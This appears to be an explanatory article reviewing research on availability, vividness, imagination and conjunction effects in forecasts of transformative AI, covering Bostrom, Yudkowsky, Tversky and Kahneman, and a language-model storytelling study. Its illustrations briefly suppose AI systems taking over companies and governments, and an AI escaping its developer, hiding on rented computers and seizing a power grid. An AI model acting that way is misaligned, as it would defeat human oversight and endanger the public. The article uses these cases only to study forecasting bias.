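# Cognitive biases in forecasting transformative AI: vividness, availability and scenario effects

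## What are vividness, availability and scenario effects?

Vividness, availability and scenario effects are related ways in which describing or imagining an event changes how likely or important it seems. Psychologists have studied these effects since the early 1970s, mostly with questions that have known answers, such as how common a kind of word is or how many people die of a given disease. Since the early 2000s, writers on catastrophic risk have asked whether the same effects distort beliefs about artificial intelligence, where the answers are not yet known and many of the best-known accounts of the future are stories.

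Suppose a woman reads a month-by-month story in which AI systems take control of the companies that built them, and then of governments. She put the chance of such a takeover by 2050 at 10% before reading it, and puts it at 25% afterwards. Part of that rise may come from learning facts about how companies train and test their systems, or from seeing a route to takeover that had never occurred to her. In that case, her 10% was too low for a reason she can now name. The rest may come from the way the story was told, with its characters, dates and suspense.

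Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way of dividing the two in principle:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a takeover is coming, divided by its probability if none is coming. The reader's odds tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3, so what she read should be three times as probable if a takeover is coming as if none is. The story's existence cannot justify that increase, because a capable writer could produce it in either case, but the facts and arguments in it might. A scenario effect is a change in someone's probabilities or priorities caused by reading, hearing or writing a scenario, beyond what its evidence warrants. Here, it is whatever part of the increase the facts and arguments do not support. The reader cannot calculate it precisely because she has no exact figure for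 the likelihood ratio. But if an equally well-made story about AI research stalling would have moved her odds just as far the other way, much of the increase came from which story she happened to read.

### Why AI forecasts lean on judgement

A scenario describes one possible future as a connected sequence of events. A probability forecast uses a number to state how likely an event is, usually by a given date, such as "20% by 2040". A reader can find a scenario coherent and still assign it a very low probability.

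The event being forecast is usually transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on society comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, admits that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), list some advances that might qualify, such as systems that outperform people across a wide range of jobs or make major contributions to science, but point out that it is far from obvious what it would mean for these to bring about change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The definition specifies how large the effect must be but not what form it would take. Someone who has to make a numerical forecast will probably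 imagine a particular form, and it is likely to be one they have seen before.

Someone estimating whether a couple will divorce can begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Transformative AI is defined by comparison with two past cases, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and neither began with a machine that could reason. A forecaster can widen the comparison to all major technologies, but choosing which cases to include is then a judgement. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay from the effective altruism community, contrasts the study of misaligned AI (AI with aims that conflict with those of people) with fields that have precise, tested concepts such as temperature and sea level. Analysts of misaligned AI have abstract arguments, ambiguous terms, rough analogies, the behaviour of existing systems,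 and a single data point in the evolution of human intelligence. The essay's example of an existing system, a program that plays video games, is now dated. Current systems write software and carry out long tasks, and their behaviour is better evidence, though it is still not a precedent for the transition as a whole.

Forecasters of transformative AI also get feedback late. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred days can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days with that forecast. Someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 may have to wait until 2040, and that one outcome cannot show whether 30% was the right number. Questions about next year's AI test scores resolve sooner, but answering them well does not guarantee skill at forecasting transformative AI. Forecasters therefore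 fall back on judgement, which tends to follow patterns that psychologists can describe.

### Availability, simulation and vividness

A heuristic is a quick mental method that usually gives a good approximate answer, but it can also produce biases, which are systematic errors. The availability heuristic is judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Availability* (1973). In one study, they chose five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) that occur more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first, and asked 152 people which of the two positions was more common for each. Of these, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words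 with K in third place.

People who rely on the availability heuristic can still be right because, as Tversky and Kahneman stressed, frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. Their *Judgement under uncertainty* (1974) called such heuristics "highly economical and usually effective".

Wars, recessions and new technologies are each more or less unique, so they can't be counted as letters can. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely such events are by recalling similar cases or by trying to construct stories that lead from the present to the event. The event seems probable if many stories come to mind or one is especially compelling, and impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story does. They suggested that many readers must have temporarily thought an accidental nuclear war more likely after watching a film about one. This part of the paper was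 speculation, as they acknowledged, because all ten of their experiments used questions with correct answers.

*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) gave a separate name to the practice of judging how probable an event is by how easily one can imagine it happening. The paper compared this process to running a computer model. A person sets the starting conditions, may also choose an end state, such as American armed intervention to secure Saudi Arabia's oilfields, and looks for a path from one to the other. This produces a sense of how easily the model reaches that end state, rather than a single story, and the person takes that ease as a measure of how easily the real world would reach it. The heuristic fails whenever the mental model moves more easily in some directions than the world does. Kahneman and Tversky expected it to favour futures in which dramatic events mark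 the turning points, and to make people underestimate outcomes produced by slow, incremental change, though they noted that research was lacking.

A description is vivid to the extent that it is concrete, emotionally interesting, and close to the reader in time, space or sensory experience. For example, an account of one hospital on the night its systems fail is more vivid than the statement "AI systems could disrupt essential services." A vivid description may be easier to remember, which makes the event more available, and may supply the intermediate steps, which makes the event easier to simulate. The evidence is mixed on whether vividness also raises the probability that people assign to the event.

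### Three stages at which a story can act

A story can change which possibilities a person considers, how probable she thinks each one is, and where she then puts effort, money or attention. She can make an error at one of these stages without making one at the others.

If people dismiss outcomes they cannot picture, a story about one they had overlooked corrects a real mistake. But the same story can also lead them to consider fewer alternatives. Tversky and Kahneman thought that constructing one scenario may inhibit others, particularly those that end differently. Someone who has just read about a sudden AI takeover may find it harder to think of a gradual loss of control over decades, or of nothing much happening.

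A complete list of possibilities does not determine how likely each one is. The reader in the opening example may have been right to add the takeover route to her list, even if 25% was too high. A well-written scenario can therefore help a reader notice a possibility and also lead her to overestimate its probability.

People can misdirect effort even when their probability estimates are accurate. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observed that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. An official with accurate probabilities could still make that mistake, because a defence against a pictured attack is easier to design and justify. Conversely, a foundation that overrates one takeover story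 may still spend well if the research it funds would help against many kinds of AI failure. Researchers therefore can't infer that funders misallocate money from an experiment in which readers raise their estimates, or that anyone's probabilities are wrong from a lopsided budget.

### Bostrom's good-story bias

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early, compact statement of the worry that stories distort beliefs about catastrophe. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described dangers that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argued that nobody can learn about these dangers by trial and error, because there may be no chance to learn from the first error, and that people may find it hard to take them seriously because they have never witnessed one.

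Bostrom supposed that films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, since much of what people hear about the future is fiction. Writers and studios choose futures that will hold an audience, whether or not they are probable. Futures that make good stories will therefore seem more familiar and real than they should, and people will overrate their probability. Bostrom called this the good-story bias. His example was a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no successor civilisation. Hardly anyone has seen such a film, because it would be no fun to watch, yet he thought this ending might be much more probable than one in which human heroes repel an invasion of monsters or robot warriors.

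Bostrom concluded that someone who believes in the bias should lower her probability for dramatic hypotheses and raise it for boring ones. Among existential risks, this shifts probability towards those that are hard to fit into a story that sells, and it may also raise the total probability of existential catastrophe. Readers often take the argument instead as a reason to discount talk of catastrophe.

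Correcting for a bias towards good stories can raise or lower the total probability a person gives to catastrophe. Suppose she gives 6% to catastrophes that make good stories, 1% to catastrophes that do not, and 93% to survival. If she cuts the dramatic catastrophes to 4% and raises the undramatic ones to 5%, her total rises from 7% to 9%. If she raises the undramatic ones only to 2%, it falls to 6%. The total rises when the undramatic catastrophes gain more than the dramatic ones lose, and the probability of survival then falls by the difference. This can be reasonable because narrow escapes are good stories too, so a reader who corrects for the bias should also trust them less. In Bostrom's own example of an overrated story the heroes win, and he remarked in a note that fiction about disasters seems to lean towards happy endings.

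For AI, the correction can lower the estimated probability of some scenarios and raise that of others. Bostrom thought extermination in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely, and noted that the idea was common in the mass media. But he placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth in his rough ranking of sudden routes to extinction. In his example, a machine is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. That scenario has no battle or hero. He also took seriously an even less dramatic future, in which evolutionary competition slowly wears away what people value. Discounting AI catastrophe in general because it resembles science fiction corrects for the robot war but overlooks the risks that make poor stories.

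The argument is weak because Bostrom offered no experiment to support its premise that fiction shifts probabilities. He called the existing data on biases in risk estimation ambiguous. About three quarters of motorists considered themselves safer than the typical driver, which suggests undue optimism. The public was widely believed to overestimate heavily publicised dangers such as plane crashes, which suggests undue alarm, but one then-recent study found the data consistent with rational estimates. He added that even firm evidence about personal risks would need to be applied to existential risks with care. The good-story bias is therefore a reason for suspicion, but its size has not been measured, so forecasters cannot use it to calculate how many percentage points to adjust their estimates.

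Bostrom's conclusion about undramatic catastrophes has received less attention than the name of the bias. The entry on the bias at LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, once said that people might underrate quick, unannounced extinction because it makes a boring story. An editor cut that sentence, commenting that the point did not seem prominent in the bias itself. This was only one edit, but it removed the conclusion of Bostrom's argument. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on psychology. It argues that catastrophe may well come from interactions among social, cultural and natural processes, many of which would not look like global risks on their own.

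### Yudkowsky's application of bias research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, connected the worry to experimental research in a chapter on how about a dozen findings might affect someone estimating the chance of a global disaster. For availability, he cited studies in which people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease did, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. Their errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with how often two newspapers reported each kind of death.

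Yudkowsky next observed that journalists writing about AI kept citing the *Terminator* films. They seemed to him to recall the plot as a historical case that might happen again, rather than mistake it for prophecy. He called this generalisation from fictional evidence and related it to Bostrom's good-story bias, adding that not all good stories are presented as fiction. An expert's forecast can have the same appeal as a film, and readers have less reason to be on guard. To support his claim, he cited experiments in which seeing even an arbitrary number pulled people's later estimates towards it, and asked how much more a whole book or film might do. This is a reasonable conjecture, but those experiments did not test it.

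Yudkowsky thought a detailed story can inflate a sense of safety as easily as a sense of danger. For example, someone might explain that a United Nations commission will develop a hazardous technology first, keep it from spreading and hold on until a defence is ready. The plan works only if every step succeeds, but the detail makes it sound more secure than it is. This is related to the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Humanity has no extinction of its own to remember, so he thought people may underestimate that risk too. He also warned against using bias research mainly to find fault with opponents.

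One of his examples was his own earlier forecast, which gave a 90% chance that artificial intelligence would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. By 2008, he called the statement "complete gibberish" because he could no longer say where the numbers had come from. He also acknowledged how far he was extrapolating, and wrote that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks.

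## Does imagining an event make it seem more likely?

People who have just imagined or explained an outcome usually judge it more likely than people who have imagined a different one. Psychologists have found this with elections, football seasons, arrests and illnesses, though they disagree about why. But an outcome that is hard to picture can seem less likely after someone has tried to imagine it. There is much less evidence that vivid wording raises probability judgements when the facts stay the same.

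### Recall and judged frequency

Tversky and Kahneman's theory assumes that people can tell how easily examples would come to mind without going through them all. To test this, they gave 28 people seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of other categories they could name in two minutes. For a separate set of categories, the same people spent the two minutes naming members. Across 16 categories, the average estimate and the average number named correlated at 0.93, so people have a good sense of what they could recall.

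They then played recordings of 39 names to see whether people mistake ease of recall for frequency. Each recording had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One set of listeners recalled an average of 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. The true difference was only one name, so a slight bias was enough to produce the mistake. We can't infer from this how badly people would misjudge a list of ten women and thirty men.

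Recall is little help with events that nobody has seen, so experiments in which people had to construct examples are closer to forecasting. In one, 54 people compared two diagrams, the first with three rows of eight Xs and the second with nine rows of two. They judged which had more paths from top to bottom, where a path passes through one X in each row. Both have 512, but 46 people thought the first had more, and the median guesses were 40 for the first and 18 for the second. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the paths in the first diagram being shorter and easier to see. Both medians were far too low because people extrapolated from the few paths they could see at a glance.

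Whether people rely on how easily examples come to mind depends on how the problem is presented. In another diagram, each of six rows had five Xs and one O. Of 73 people, 54 wrongly thought that there were more all-X paths than paths with exactly one O. Tversky and Kahneman gave 82 other people the same problem as a card game, in which six players each draw a card from a deck that is five-sixths Xs, and 71 got the order right. They used the proportion of Xs, which the card version stated outright.

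Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, which asked whether letters appear more often in first or third place in words, is also the most disputed. By the word count they used, only eight English consonants are more common in third place, and they chose five of those eight. Someone who had correctly learned that most consonants are more common in first place would get these five wrong without using the availability heuristic. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*, tested a wider range of letters in German. Their participants' estimates rose and fell with the true frequencies, but were too high for rare positions and too low for common ones. How many words people could produce, and how quickly, did not predict the estimates well. This objection does not apply to the experiment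 with lists of famous names, which is better evidence that memorable items seem more numerous.

### The feeling of ease

The famous-names experiment does not show what people relied on. They may have noticed that the famous names came to mind easily, as the availability heuristic requires. Or they may have recalled some names, found that most were women, and answered accordingly. The second explanation would make the heuristic almost trivial, since everyone judges from what comes to mind.

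In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested whether people judge by the content of what they recall or by how easily they recall it, using a design in which the two explanations predict opposite results. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or six or twelve when they had behaved unassertively. Six examples were fairly easy to recall, but twelve were difficult. If people judge by content, women who described twelve examples of their own assertiveness should consider themselves more assertive than women who described six. If people judge by ease, the difficulty of recalling twelve should make women consider themselves less assertive.

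On average, the ratings followed ease of recall rather than the number of examples. Women who described six assertive acts rated their own assertiveness at 6.3 on a ten-point scale, while those who described twelve rated it at 5.2. With unassertive acts, the ratings rose from 5.2 after six examples to 6.2 after twelve. There were only about ten women in each condition, and the pattern fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second experiment with 158 students reproduced it more convincingly, but with smaller differences of about half a point on a nine-point scale. To check whether people had run out of good examples and padded the longer lists with weak ones, the researchers had independent judges rate the last two examples from a sample of the lists. Those from the longer lists were at least as extreme as those from the shorter ones.

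If people treat ease of recall as information, they should ignore it when they can attribute it to something else. In a third experiment, Schwarz and colleagues gave participants a reason to discount the feeling of ease, and it no longer influenced their judgments. *The availability heuristic revisited* reports a similar test of frequency estimates. Students gave the lowest estimates when they believed that an irrelevant feature of the setting had helped them remember, and the highest when they believed it had hindered them. These results match the prediction, but the test included only 28 students.

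Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled the now much larger body of research to test whether the feeling of ease explains the effect. They found a medium-sized difference in judgments between people who listed few examples and people who listed many, and ease explained only about a third to a half of it. They estimated that selective publication of positive results had inflated the average effect by up to a third, but the effect is still fairly secure.

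Thinking more about a possibility therefore does not always make it seem more probable. A person who easily thinks of two ways AI could cause a disaster may think a disaster more likely than a person who has struggled to list ten. The second person has more reasons for concern, and she struggled mostly because she had to list so many.

### Causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested judgments about causes of death rather than word lists. Some participants chose the more common of two causes. Others estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes, with the true figure for one of them as a guide. People thought homicide killed more Americans than suicide, although suicide killed about twice as many. Yudkowsky's comparison of accidents with disease came from the same study.

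People overestimated rare causes of death in general and underestimated common ones. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic deaths than for quiet ones that were equally frequent. Only the second pattern points to availability. Anyone who had a rough idea of the figures and, being unsure, kept their estimates towards the middle would produce the first, as Sedlmeier and colleagues' participants did with letters. People's errors closely matched newspaper coverage, but this doesn't establish that newspapers caused them, because editors and readers may find the same deaths memorable.

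Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, compared four possible mechanisms for how people judge the frequency of risks. Two did best, and almost equally well. In one, people recall cases among those they know personally. In the other, they have a general sense of how common each risk is, and their estimates drift towards the average. People do misjudge these frequencies, but psychologists still dispute how much vivid reporting contributes. When an event has never happened, people have no cases to recall and no experience of its frequency, so they have to rely on what they can imagine.

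### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Both groups saw the same campaign and had access to the same news, so their answers should have been the same on average, and the gap is a nearly pure scenario effect. The instruction must have shifted the estimates of at least one group, but the gap doesn't show which group moved further from a sensible estimate.

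Carroll's second experiment had less clear-cut results. He asked 93 undergraduates to imagine that the previous year's champion college football team would have a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season match, but their predictions of its wins and losses did not differ reliably from the others'. Because the effect of imagining appeared in only one of two closely related measures, it may well be small, or it may depend on how much the question lets people answer from impressions.

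Other researchers found the same basic result with events in people's own lives. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from 1985) describes earlier work in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In the same project, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. This change in behaviour could reflect a stronger desire for cable television as well as a revised forecast.

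Sherman and colleagues tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine. They told students that a disease, which was in fact invented, was spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches, headaches and low energy, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine having the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

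This experiment matters for AI forecasting because it links difficulty imagining an event to underestimating its likelihood. The disease was fictional, so the students had no statistics and little to go on besides how easily they could picture it. A forecaster who can't imagine a convincing way for a machine to gain political power may likewise conclude that it is unlikely. That inference is sometimes sound, because impossible things are hard to imagine in detail, but difficulty picturing a real condition such as an inflamed liver doesn't make it any less common.

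Imagination can also correct an estimate. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports that Sinclair and colleagues (2021) improved people's perception of COVID-19 risk by pairing facts about it with imagined consequences. In a related paper, only older adults perceived a higher risk of spreading the virus after imagining a personalised scenario. The facts are important because they let people check what they had imagined against a known risk, which Carroll's students could not do with an election that had not yet taken place.

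### From imagining to believing

Earlier studies had found that explaining a hypothetical event made it seem more likely, and psychologists had suggested that this was because explaining an event builds causal links between it and the present. Carroll ran his experiments partly to test this idea. He asked some participants to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their forecasts did not differ from those of participants who had only imagined it. He concluded that ease of imagining could account for the effect by itself.

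Derek Koehler offered a different account in his 1991 review of this literature, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. He argued that to explain or imagine an outcome, a person must first temporarily assume that it is true. Suppose a student has to imagine a Carter victory. She assumes that Carter wins and asks how well this fits with what she knows, so she is now thinking about how he wins rather than who will win. She then reads ambiguous evidence, such as a close poll in Ohio, as the beginning of a late surge, and looks for more information that would help explain a Carter victory. By the end, she has a well-developed case for one outcome and has given little thought to the other, so she is more confident that Carter will win than she was before.

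According to Koehler, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, with or without mental pictures. The availability account attributes the increase to how easily the outcome, or arguments for it, come to mind afterwards. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in practice, because a person who has spent ten minutes on one hypothesis will also find it easier to recall. Both fit Carroll's finding that explanation added nothing. They also fit the experiment with the invented disease, because a student who can't make sense of having the symptoms has formed neither a plausible case nor a clear image.

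If imagery causes the effect, plainer language might reduce it. If people instead neglect alternatives because they have adopted a working hypothesis, plainer language will change little, and they would do better to work through a different outcome with the same care. Koehler's account also applies to scenario writers, who may spend months assuming that a future is true in order to describe it.

Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that people tend to imagine scenarios in which most things stay as they are, because it is extremely hard to follow several factors that change at once and affect one another. In a conflict, people can think of their own plans more easily than their opponent's. A mediocre chess player therefore treats the opponent's strategy as fixed, and discovers new possibilities when the players switch sides. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fallacy of initiative and presented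 it as a conjecture. In forecasts about AI, it would lead people to imagine the technology advancing quickly while governments, companies and criminals carry on as before. This could make the outcome look either worse or better than it should, depending on how those groups would respond.

### Vividness

Participants in the imagination experiments actively imagine the outcome, whereas someone given a vivid description may only read it. Whether vividness by itself affects judgement is therefore a separate question. It is hard to test fairly because a vivid account usually contains more facts than a dull one, so a fair test has to vary the style while keeping the information the same.

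Taylor and Thompson (1982), in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, reviewed experiments on whether vivid information affects people's judgements more than dull information. The experiments compared concrete wording with dull wording, text with and without photographs, and video with print. Most found little or no difference. Case histories, however, often swayed people more than statistics did. Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the reason, because people might make poor use of statistics. They also thought that vividness might matter more when a striking message competes with a dull one for attention, but few of the experiments had included such competition. Messages compete in this way in news feeds and bookshops.

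Many people believe that vivid messages are powerful. In *The Vividness Effect*, Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988) found that colourful language did not make a message more persuasive, although people expected it to persuade others. Vivid details can even distract. In *Vividness Can Undermine the Persuasiveness of Messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) found that people who were not concentrating remembered less of a vivid message and were less persuaded by it. A later meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola (2016), which statistically combined the results of many studies, found that vivid messages had a modest advantage on average. The effect of vividness is thus probably small, and its direction can depend on how closely the audience is paying attention.

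Several meta-analyses have compared the effects of stories and statistics. Allen and Preiss (1997) found statistics slightly more persuasive. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Freling and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes are more persuasive than statistics chiefly when people are emotionally involved because the threat is severe or concerns their own health. A story about an AI catastrophe would seem to meet the severity condition. But most of this research concerns medical and consumer decisions, for which statistics exist, and it measures persuasion more often than judgments of probability. A message can make people want a policy without making them think the danger is more likely, so experiments with messages about AI risk need to measure both.

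### The As-If Machine

Personalised stories were once too expensive to produce for large numbers of people, which limited tests of how personal a description can be. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed that limit with a language model. A participant first answers questions about her life. The system then writes the opening of a story in which a policy risk has come true for her, and she continues it for six or seven minutes. When she pauses, the system suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore. Participants supplied the feelings in the stories, while the model mostly added physical detail and structure.

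The researchers ran two experiments, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and the other on cyberattacks against satellites (894). In the first, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, they wrote about an ordinary day on which an attack disrupted satellite services. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the same subject, and the other used the same writing system to write an unrelated story about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

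The risk felt closer in both experiments, and by nearly the same amount. Participants who wrote about it scored 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations higher on closeness than those who read the experts' story, and 0.80 and 0.90 higher than those who wrote about something else. A difference of 0.36 puts the average writer above roughly 64% of the readers. Attitudes to policy were less consistent:

| Difference in policy support (standard deviations) | Science funding | Satellite security |
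|---|---|---|
| Compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Compared with writing an unrelated story | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.67 |

Familiarity may explain some of this contrast. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing the story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading and by 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. It had almost no effect on the other participants' support. Science funding had also received about thirty times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology predicted views on science funding better than views on satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a simulated experience changes attitudes most when people do not yet hold firm ones. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not manipulate how firm people's opinions were and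 the two experiments used different questions.

The closeness result held up for both topics, but part of it follows almost automatically from the task. One of the statements used to measure closeness was "I can clearly imagine how cuts to scientific funding could affect me, personally," and people who have just spent six minutes imagining that ought to agree. The comparison with the experts' story in the science experiment is also uneven, because that story described a new treatment curing a girl's cancer, while the participants wrote about a patient who could not get care. The researchers took their measurements immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how long the changes last.

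Detail also gave participants something to object to. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait ranked second among both the things participants praised and the things they complained about, with some calling it unrealistic. One participant in the satellite experiment described the story as "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Others said they became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about funding as a public question.

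The main outcomes were closeness and policy support, neither of which measures perceived probability. Someone can feel that a satellite attack would ruin her day and want the government to spend more on preventing one without thinking an attack any more likely than before. That may be reasonable, since many participants discovered how much of their daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites. The consequences they learned about are a good reason to support protection, whatever the probability of an attack.

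## Why can a detailed story seem likelier than the outcome it ends in?

Every detail a writer adds to a forecast is another way for it to be wrong. A story in which an AI system escapes from its developer, hides on rented computers and takes over a power grid can't be more probable than the escape alone. It can still seem more probable because each event helps explain the next. People also make the reverse mistake of underrating an outcome that could happen in many ways when nobody has named them.

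### The conjunction rule

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability of A, because A happens whenever both do and may also happen without B. If 12 out of 100 possible futures contain an escape, then 12 or fewer contain an escape followed by a blackout. This is true however closely the two events are connected. Judging the combination more likely than one of its events is called the conjunction fallacy.

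Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily judge a detailed description more probable than a broader one that includes it. They told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

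Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her description better than "bank teller" alone. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

A plausible cause can make a story about the future seem likelier, just as a good match can. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was a different person in the survey, the error rate fell to 29%. Each fact was as common as before, but the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. In a problem about a businessman under police investigation, students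 ranked "killed one of his employees" as more probable when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive makes a statement seem more probable when the motive is plausible but readers would not have thought of it unprompted.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in forecasts. In 1982, one group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. Professional forecasters made similar errors with political events. The two researchers suspected that people find it more natural to judge how likely a flood would be after an earthquake, and that this higher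 probability raises their estimate for the pair. Each student saw only one version, and readers of a published scenario are in the same position because they rarely see the bare outcome beside it.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the supposed conjunction fallacy is largely a matter of language. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. "And" can also join two groups instead of describing their overlap, as when a hotel welcomes "families and business travellers".

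Tversky and Kahneman had already tried several ways of ruling out such readings:

| Version of the Linda problem | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Rate them, with the first reading "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose one statement to bet on, for $10 | 56% |
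| Rate each from 1 to 9, after several courses in statistics | 36% |

Clearer wording and training both reduced the error, so the original 85% probably overstates how many people would make it once they understood the question. But more than half still made it when the question was hard to misread. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version that never mentioned probability. They asked people to bet on which of several colour sequences would appear when a die with four green faces and two red ones was rolled 20 times. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the front, so it could appear only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 people who played for real money, 65% preferred the longer sequence, in which the mix of colours looked more like the die's.

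Counting people made a larger difference in another problem. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% wrongly gave the combination the higher figure. When the questions asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Adding that question to the percentage version reduced errors from 65% to 31%. This suggests that people make fewer errors when they see one group as part of another, and that counts are one way to help them see it. Later experiments that varied these two factors separately also suggest this.

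Kahneman and Hertwig designed experiments together to settle the matter, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and published mixed results in 2001. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021) with 1,032 people, each of whom saw one description of Linda. The average estimate was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". Another group averaged 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists", which can't easily mean two separate groups, so the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the effect.

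The same people also judged James, an artistic dropout from a bohemian family, and the effect disappeared. They estimated that 18.4 in 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. One possible reason is that the added detail fitted James less well. They thought that 58 in 100 people like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 in 100 people like James were artists. The conjunction fallacy is real, but it depends on the material. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had built their problems to produce it, so their percentages don't measure how often people make the error when they read about AI.

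### Support theory

The conjunction fallacy involves two different events, but people also give different probabilities to one event when someone describes it in two ways. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If A and B are the only alternatives, then

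judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of the specific ways it could come about. Unpacking an outcome tends to make it seem better supported, and so more probable. Unpacking the alternative lowers the outcome's judged probability. The list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make the ones they already knew about more prominent.

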